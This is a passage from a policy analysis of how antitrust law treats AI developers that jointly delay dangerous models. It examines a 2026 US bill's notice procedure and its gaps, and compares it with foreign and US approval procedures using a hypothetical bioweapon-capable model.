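The bill does not require companies to say when the delay will end, to renew the notice or to report that they have resumed competing, though they might reasonably think that the "scope" of a restriction includes its length. A delay prompted by a specific fault could continue after engineers had fixed it. The companies' defence would then weaken, since they would no longer be reducing a risk, but customers who did not know about the agreement could hardly sue over it. Congress could solve most of this problem by limiting each notice to, say, 90 days and requiring a new one for any extension.

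The protection would also be permanent unless Congress repealed it. When Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015, it set the law to expire after about ten years unless renewed. An expiry date would be more useful here, because no country appears to have tried a notice procedure for joint delays of AI.

Unlike section 708 and European law, the bill also has no test of whether a smaller restriction would have worked. Companies that acted in good faith could have a complete defence against damages even if they stopped all training for a year when delaying one feature by a month would have been enough. A court might treat the excess as a sign of bad faith, but it would have no reason to if the companies were merely too cautious.

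The ban on price-fixing also has a gap. The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, but it contains no such statement about agreements to delay or limit AI.

For example, three developers might agree that only a few customers should have access to a model with strong hacking abilities, and that each company should therefore charge at least $1,000 a month for it. They could argue that a high price limits "use". A judge might well conclude that the companies wanted the money, but could not use the ban to reject their argument. The companies might also argue that Congress left joint limits out of the ban on purpose.

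The drafters may have had a sensible reason for the omission. An agreement to keep a model from certain customers is arguably a boycott, so applying the whole ban to joint limits could undo their protection. Congress could instead forbid price-fixing and exchanges of price information in every case, but allow the refusals to supply that a joint limit requires.

The sponsors describe the ban without mentioning its gap. The bill "explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts" and other unrelated anticompetitive conduct, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's office says in its one-page summary that companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", but the bill would let them coordinate tests or share staff without telling anyone.

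The one-page summary and Banks's announcement concentrate on Chinese theft and sharing information about threats, and neither mentions joint delays. Schiff's longer announcement mentions delays, but only to the deployment of "high-risk AI models", whereas the bill also covers development and training. Much of the support the sponsors quote is also for information sharing. Google, the only leading AI developer on their list of supporters, praised the bill for letting companies "share threat intelligence" and work on standards and benchmarks. Gale Slater of American Compass, a think tank, called the exemption "well crafted" to minimise the risk from rivals sharing information. These endorsements are weak evidence that the same supporters would back a six-month joint delay.

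Companies would learn whether the bill had protected them only if somebody sued, which is perhaps its most serious weakness for them. Plaintiffs have four years to bring an antitrust claim, and the Department's failure to seek an injunction would not bind them. A cautious lawyer might therefore still advise a company against a long delay, although the bill's purpose is to remove such doubts.

### How the drafters defend the notice procedure

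Just Security defends the lack of official approval because it saves time. Researchers may find a weakness that also affects rival models and need to fix it before an attacker finds it. Review letters would take too long, and busy researchers may not ask their own company's lawyers if the legal analysis will be slow. Small developers, which do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, have fewer lawyers to ask.

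The paper, written at an institute that advised the bill's sponsors, also argues that the safeguards would make abuse "highly unlikely". Companies would bear the burden of proof, need internal controls, have to give notice of delays and face injunctions. Anything beyond a good-faith effort to reduce a covered risk would remain subject to ordinary antitrust penalties.

These safeguards should work fairly well against companies that use safety as a pretext. A plaintiff who managed to obtain their internal messages would have a good chance of finding the real motive, and the companies would then face treble damages. The safeguards do much less about an agreement made in good faith that is too broad or lasts too long, because nearly all of them concern the companies' purpose. The exception is the injunction against conduct that increases risk, but a delay that is merely wasteful does not increase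 risk.

The public would depend on the understaffed Antitrust Division to notice a bad joint delay, because no other authority would be guaranteed to learn of one. One member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel, who preferred review letters to an exemption, wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

### The precedent of 2014 and 2015

The sponsors present the bill as an extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Before that law, some companies hesitated to warn competitors about cyber attacks because their lawyers had warned that sharing information might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies' April 2014 statement did not resolve these concerns, and Congress passed the act 20 months later.

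Just Security expects AI to need both steps too. It would welcome a statement from the agencies on AI security, and in April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. But Just Security notes that another 20-month wait for legislation would be long in an industry that changes so quickly.

The 2015 act is a good precedent for sharing information about threats. According to Just Security, it may not have changed much about what companies could lawfully do, but it made the law far clearer. Congress took little risk in protecting exchanges that were probably legal already. By contrast, an agreement among rivals to delay their products is probably illegal today, and may be illegal per se. The bill would change the law on such agreements, and the past decade of experience with the 2015 act does not show how that would turn out.

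The bill copies the wording of the 2015 act's immunity, but it is stricter than the act in requiring companies to prove their purpose.

On other points, the bill is looser than the 2015 act. The act's ban on price-fixing applies to everything the act permits. The act also forbids exchanges of customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning", but the bill omits both prohibitions. The second omission is understandable, because AI developers could hardly warn one another about an unreleased model without mentioning future plans. But a company that learns when its rival will release a model, and what the model can do, learns much more than it would from a list of attackers' internet addresses.

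### Three drafts in five weeks

Before the sponsors introduced a separate bill, they tried to add its contents to the annual defence bill. Latta proposed this in the House through *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which means senators can call it up later.

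| Draft | Date in 2026 | What companies could do about a joint delay | Who would receive the notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latta's amendment | 18 June | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate it | Attorney General and FTC |
| Schiff and Banks's amendment | 13 July | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate it | Attorney General |
| Separate bill | 23 July | Coordinate it or enter into an agreement | Head of the Antitrust Division |

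The July bill's most important change is from exchanging information to entering into agreements, which makes clear that a delay the companies agree on is protected. Under the earlier wording, a court might have protected only their talks about it.

Latta's amendment also gave officials more control than the July bill does. Companies would have had no exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", so an official could have ended the protection without first convincing a judge. The July bill leaves these questions to a court, which makes the protection more dependable for companies but slower for the government to remove. It also drops the FTC's right to receive notices.

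The sponsors also changed the order of the risks. Latta's list began with weapons and put foreign theft fifth. The July bill puts foreign theft first and adds distillation to that item, which fits the sponsors' emphasis on China.

None of these drafts appears to have become law by early December 2026. Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before negotiations. The article's headline says they "sought to add" it, which suggests that it did not survive. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill by mid-October. *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, an update from the trade association ASA, described a vote on a compromise as unlikely before the November elections.

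The House referred the separate bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by late August, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The administration's later charge of "moat-digging", reported by Law360, concerned a broader exemption but is unlikely to help this one. Unless Congress passes the bill, or a defence bill that includes it, before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

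## Testing each procedure on a dangerous AI capability

Suppose that safety testers at Alder, an imaginary AI developer, discover one Monday that the company's unreleased model can give serious help with making a biological weapon. For instance, it can spot the laboratory mistakes that usually cause amateurs to fail. Two rivals, Birch and Cedar, are training models of similar strength, and Alder expects those models to have the same ability within weeks.

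Alder can do two useful things without anyone's permission. It can hold back its own model, and it can tell the government. Neither requires an agreement with a competitor. But Alder also wants to do four things with Birch and Cedar:

1. warn them about the danger, so that they know what to look for;
2. share the tests that revealed it, and any safeguards that reduce it;
3. agree that none of them will release a model of this strength for 30 days;
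4. pause all training runs above a certain size until the safeguards work.

### The legal risk of each step

The steps are listed from least to most risky under American law. A warning commits Alder to nothing, and Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. But a warning could also reveal release dates or pricing plans, which Felstead counts among the information that can weaken competition, so Alder should describe the hazard and leave out the model's price and launch date. Birch would still learn roughly how strong Alder's next model is, however carefully Alder words the warning.

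Sharing tests is somewhat riskier because engineers at rival companies would have to talk repeatedly. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been a reason. Alder would have to go further, since its dangerous model is unreleased. Joint work on safety tests would probably count as a research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which would assure the companies of review under the rule of reason. But that assurance covers only people who are making or performing a contract, so a series of phone calls between engineers would not qualify.

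The 30-day hold carries much more risk because it is an output restraint. A court that applied the per se rule would not ask whether 30 days was reasonable or whether the danger was real.

The training pause belongs to the same legal category, but it has no fixed end, and the companies would have to check up on one another because outsiders cannot tell whether Cedar is still training a model as easily as they can tell whether it has released one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that binding commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but also help plaintiffs prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

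A harmless step can also be used as evidence that a company took a riskier one. If Alder telephoned its rivals on Monday, and Birch and Cedar had each announced a delay by Thursday, a plaintiff would ask what the executives had discussed. Alder could reduce this risk by warning its rivals in writing, without mentioning its own plans or asking for a reply. It could also ask a government agency to pass the warning on.

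But warnings alone may not keep dangerous models off the market. Felstead cites a 2023 open letter that asked all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow. If that is right, the companies might still need an agreement before any of them would wait, even if they warned one another.

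### What each procedure would offer

The table below applies the five questions to each procedure. The shortest waits date from 2020, when authorities put other work aside, and none includes the time the companies need to prepare.

| Procedure | Wait | Who decides | Protects against | What becomes public | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian interim authorisation | Usually 1 to 2 business days in 2020; normal target 28 days | ACCC | All claims under Australian competition law | Application and decision | ACCC revokes it or makes a final decision, or the applicants withdraw |
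| European comfort or guidance letter | 2 days in 2020; about 7 months in 2025 | European Commission | In practice, only the Commission | The letter, some weeks later | Commission withdraws it |
| Section 708 agreement and plan of action | 210 days in 2020 | Sponsoring agency and Attorney General | Federal, state and private antitrust claims in the US | Agreement and plan, but not classified records | After five years, or sooner if officials end it |
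| US business review letter | 5 to 8 days in 2020; normally 3 to 6 months | Justice Department | In practice, only the Justice Department | Request and reply | After one year in 2020; Department can withdraw it |
| British exclusion order | 9 days for groceries, with backdating | A minister | All claims under the British prohibition | The order and the companies' notices | Expiry date or a further order |
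| Notice under the 2026 US bill | None | Nobody, unless someone sues | Antitrust damages claims in the US, if the companies prove their purpose | Nothing | The bill sets no end date |

Whether each authority would approve Alder's four steps is a matter of judgement. The next table assumes that Alder has good evidence of the danger.

| Procedure | Warning | Shared tests | 30-day hold | Training pause |
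| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian interim authorisation | Yes | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| European letter | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Section 708 | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| US business review letter | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| British exclusion order | Yes | Yes | If the minister wishes | If the minister wishes |
| 2026 US bill | Yes, without notice | Yes, without notice | Yes, with notice | Yes, with notice |

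Nearly every authority would approve the warning and the shared tests, but these are the steps that least need approval. Alder should probably send its warning at once, because even a week's wait would be dangerous and the legal risk is small.

The hold is much harder to clear. At FEMA's pace in 2020, a section 708 agreement and its first plan would take seven times as long as the hold. A business review letter might arrive in time if the Justice Department revived its seven-day target, but it would not bind Alder's subscribers. So no American procedure now in force could protect the hold before it ended, unless officials had prepared one beforehand.

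The ACCC could probably act fastest. It can weigh safety against lost competition, and a hold is easy to undo because the companies could release their models the day after it ended. But the ACCC would have to rely largely on Alder's evidence, as it did on the banks' evidence. A training pause would be harder to approve on an interim basis because a developer outside the agreement might overtake the three companies during it, and ending the pause would not restore their position.

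The European Commission answered the sedative makers in two days, but it wanted them to cooperate, and their plan would increase supply. Alder would be asking it to approve a plan that reduces supply, without the emergency framework that the drug makers had used.

### Why an AI danger is harder to clear than a shortage

Publicity did little harm to most applicants in 2020, because everyone already knew that masks and sedatives were scarce. But hardly anyone would know about Alder's discovery. An application on a public register would reveal that a model with this ability existed and who had it, which could attract thieves. Even a vague application would hint at the discovery, since three leading developers would not ask to delay their best models without a serious reason.

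Alder could file a short public request and put the technical evidence in a confidential annex. Section 708 and the Justice Department's rules for review letters would allow this. The ACCC's new powers would too, but only after a declaration of exceptional circumstances, which might itself prompt speculation.

Competition officials would also struggle to judge Alder's claim. They would need to know whether the model gives an attacker more help than textbooks or existing models do, and whether engineers could build working safeguards in 30 days. One member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel thought even weighing safety against competition was "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". The American agencies have lost experienced staff, which has left those who remain more hesitant, according to Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant*.

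Other officials are better qualified to assess the danger. Noqta reports that the June 2026 executive order that set up the voluntary 30-day review of new models also provides for classified capability benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency are likely to play central roles. If CAISI confirmed that Alder's model had crossed a classified threshold, the competition officials could concentrate on whether the proposed agreement went further than necessary.

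The 30-day review might replace part of the agreement. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each chose to give the government 30 days with its new model, all three would wait without promising one another anything. But they would start waiting on different days, and any of them could decline to take part. The government and the companies have also had trouble settling which capabilities should trigger a review and how long it should last.

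The hold would also have to be worldwide, because people elsewhere could soon get access to a model Cedar released in one country. Approval from the ACCC would not stop American subscribers from suing. Companies that want protection everywhere would have to wait for the slowest authority and show evidence about a biological weapon to officials in several countries, and each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

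An agreement may not stop developers outside it. According to Just Security, SpaceXAI and the smaller start-ups do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. A deal among the Forum's members would therefore not cover them. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that foreign developers now match American models after four to six months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by four to seven months.

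This gap favours the hold over the pause. The companies could keep improving their models during a 30-day hold, so they would not lose their technical lead. They might extend it, since foreign developers cannot distil a model they cannot use. A training pause would shrink the lead each day. After six months, a foreign developer might release an equally dangerous open-weight model, whose safeguards users can cheaply remove. Felstead reports that Anthropic, which raised the idea of a coordinated pause in 2026, warned that letting the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

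It is also harder to say when a pause should end, because a dangerous ability does not disappear and the next model will probably have it too. By contrast, a shortage of sedatives is over when hospitals have enough, and farmers who cut production have no reason to continue once the surplus is gone. Anthropic accepts that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

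Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing, which Felstead analysed, would let developers resume only when they reached certain safety thresholds. This makes sense for safety but could cause competition problems. If nobody could reach the threshold, the restraint would never end. If only Alder could, it would have a commercial reason to keep the threshold high. A pause therefore needs a safety test and a date on which it ends unless someone independent of the companies agrees to extend it.

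### Whether section 708 covers AI

Section 708 gives stronger protection than anything else now available in the United States, but it applies only to agreements that serve the national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include emergency preparedness, and Congress found that national security depends on industry's ability to prepare for "natural or man-caused disasters, or acts of terrorism". An epidemic started with a model's help would clearly be a man-caused disaster. FEMA has already treated COVID-19 as a threat to the national defence, so a deliberate epidemic should qualify at least as easily.

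The government has also used the Act for AI before, in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of powerful models to report their training, security measures and safety test results. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the order relied mainly on section 705, which lets the president collect information from industry. Critics objected that the Act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues considered both arguments legally dubious. Nobody had sued over the requirement when they wrote, and the government has since rescinded the order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

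The argument about production would be stronger against Alder's hold than against a duty to report, which does not stop anyone from selling a model. But the wording of section 708 does not exclude output restraints. FEMA's 2020 draft agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service, offered the defence for any necessary "act or omission to act", and declining to release a model would be an omission.

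Other critics think the government applies the Act too broadly. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published the objection that using Title VII (which contains sections 705 and 708) to govern advanced AI gives that title a larger role than Congress intended. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets presidents of both parties subsidise favoured industries. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would use the Act's funding to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Protecting against a biological weapon fits the ordinary meaning of national defence much better than lowering the price of petrol does.

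The Volokh Conspiracy argues that powers designed for steel mills and tank factories fit badly with a dispute over AI safeguards. The criticism concerns the Act's power to compel companies, so it has less force against section 708, under which companies join agreements voluntarily.

The Attorney General must also find that the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition, and this finding is probably a bigger obstacle than the definition. An agency could pass on Alder's warning, so the companies might not need an agreement to share it. The government may also be able to stop some releases on its own authority, and companies need no antitrust clearance for a delay that the law requires. According to Just Security, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026.

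A sponsor who wanted to approve the hold would have to explain why an order would not work as well. One reason might be that export controls deal with foreign access and may not prevent a release to Americans. Another might be that officials cannot restrict a model they have not heard of, whereas Birch and Cedar know what they are training.

### When to approve first and review later

An authority that receives Alder's request can either examine it before the hold begins, or approve it at once and examine it afterwards. Approving first starts a useful agreement sooner, but it also starts a harmful one. A simple formula shows when the first effect outweighs the second:

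Net gain from approving first = T[(1 − q)h − qd] − qI

T is the length of the review in days, and q is the chance that the agreement is harmful. A sound agreement produces a benefit of h for each day it is in force. A harmful one causes a loss of d per day, plus a one-time, irreversible loss of I, such as competitors learning one another's secrets.

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.2, h is 2, d is 5 and I is 10. The expected daily benefit is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and the expected daily harm is 0.2 × 5, or 1. Each day of early approval gains 0.6 on average, but the authority must subtract 0.2 × 10, or 2, for the harm it cannot undo. If the review takes 97 days, the time FEMA spent on its agreement, the net gain is 97 × 0.6 − 2, or 56.2. If it takes seven days, the net gain is 2.2, and if it takes two, −0.8. Early approval breaks even when the review takes a little over three days.

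The result depends heavily on q:

| Chance that the agreement is harmful | 97-day review | 7-day review | 2-day review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 125.1 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 56.2 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | −12.7 | −3.7 | −3.2 |

When q is more than h/(h + d), which is about 0.29 here, the expected daily harm exceeds the expected daily benefit. Approving before the review is then a mistake however long the review takes, and a longer review makes it worse. An authority that cannot tell whether the chance of harm is 10 or 30 per cent therefore cannot use a slow review as a reason to approve at once. The decision depends heavily on the technical judgement of q, so the authority should not take its estimate from the applicants.

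If officials can examine a request properly in two days, they should usually do so before approving it. The ACCC's practice in 2020 came close to this.

In Alder's case, the formula's T cannot be more than 30, because a 30-day hold would end long before a 97-day review. This lowers the gain from 56.2 to 16. For a training pause, the value of I should be much larger because the companies might permanently lose their lead. If that value were 60, approving first would be better only if the review took more than 20 days.

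The formula also assumes that somebody eventually reviews the agreement and stops it if it is harmful, which the notice procedure in the US bill does not guarantee. Suppose a harmful agreement ran for a year because nobody examined it, when a review would have ended it after 97 days. With the original numbers, the extra 268 days would add 0.2 × 5 × 268, or 268, to the expected harm. That is almost five times the 56.2 gained by approving first. Congress could keep the bill's speed and avoid much of this loss by requiring officials to review every joint delay after it begins.

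### What governments could prepare in advance

Most of the waiting time in these procedures is spent drafting, consulting and explaining the problem to officials. Much of this work could happen before anyone discovers a dangerous model.

The companies and the government could begin by agreeing on a standard warning and a standard testing contract. The warning would have a space for the hazard but none for prices or launch dates. The contract would let engineers start work on the day of a discovery and would meet the National Cooperative Research and Production Act's requirement for a contract. Just Security questions whether the Act suits AI research, which it says moves too fast for formal contracts, but that objection is weaker if the companies have already signed one.

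The Act still excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow those that demonstrably reduce a risk, provided that the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. Only specific discoveries, such as a new dangerous capability, could trigger such an agreement. This change would protect Alder's hold from the per se rule, but perhaps not from the engineers' case. The amendment would therefore also have to require courts to count the reduction in risk as a benefit. Congress would need to define "transparent" carefully, since the companies could not publish the details of their discovery.

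New guidance from the antitrust agencies could cover the warning and the shared tests. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, has asked the agencies for more certainty about cooperation on safety testing. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, might be receptive, since he dissented when the agency withdrew its old guidelines in 2024. He is warier of an exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his view that the regulations AI companies want would be "barriers to entry" for new competitors. Officials could reduce that danger by drafting the agreements themselves, consulting start-ups and letting any developer sign.

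The government would also need reviewers who already had security clearance. A small team from CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Justice Department could be on call. The technical members would check Alder's evidence against the classified benchmarks, and the lawyers would check that the hold covered no more models than necessary. Because customers would not know about the request, one lawyer could argue against it on their behalf.

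With texts and reviewers in place, a federal agency could sponsor a voluntary agreement under section 708 and add a standing plan of action. The plan might let participants withhold models of similar strength for 30 days if the reviewers confirm that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon. Setting this up would take about seven months at FEMA's 2020 pace. Alder would then have to wait only for the reviewers' answer and a meeting with a federal official present. FEMA could start soonest because it already has its own rules. The Pentagon's standing agreements with airlines and shipowners work similarly.

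The Attorney General would have to find a standing plan necessary before knowing the details of any particular danger. The plan could also go out of date quickly. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an AI evaluation institute, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length grows eightfold in a year, while a section 708 agreement can last five years. The plan should therefore refer to benchmarks that the reviewers keep up to date rather than a fixed model size.

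Each hold should expire automatically. If Alder, Birch and Cedar wanted a second 30 days, they would have to show the reviewers that the danger remained and explain what they had done about it in the first 30. The procedure itself should last much longer, because companies can hardly build an emergency plan around a law that may soon lapse. For example, a stopgap measure keeps the protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in force only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035.

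Some antitrust experts would object even to a plan this narrow. One member of the Chamber of Commerce panel feared that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, officials would soon have to consider "myriad other such factors". Limiting the plan to weapons would make it a weaker precedent for other excuses, though companies might still press to widen the list. Companies might also use a ready-made permission too often, since a month without competition can benefit every company that takes part. The government could discourage this by publishing, after a year, how many holds it approved and how long each lasted, without disclosing what any of the models could do.
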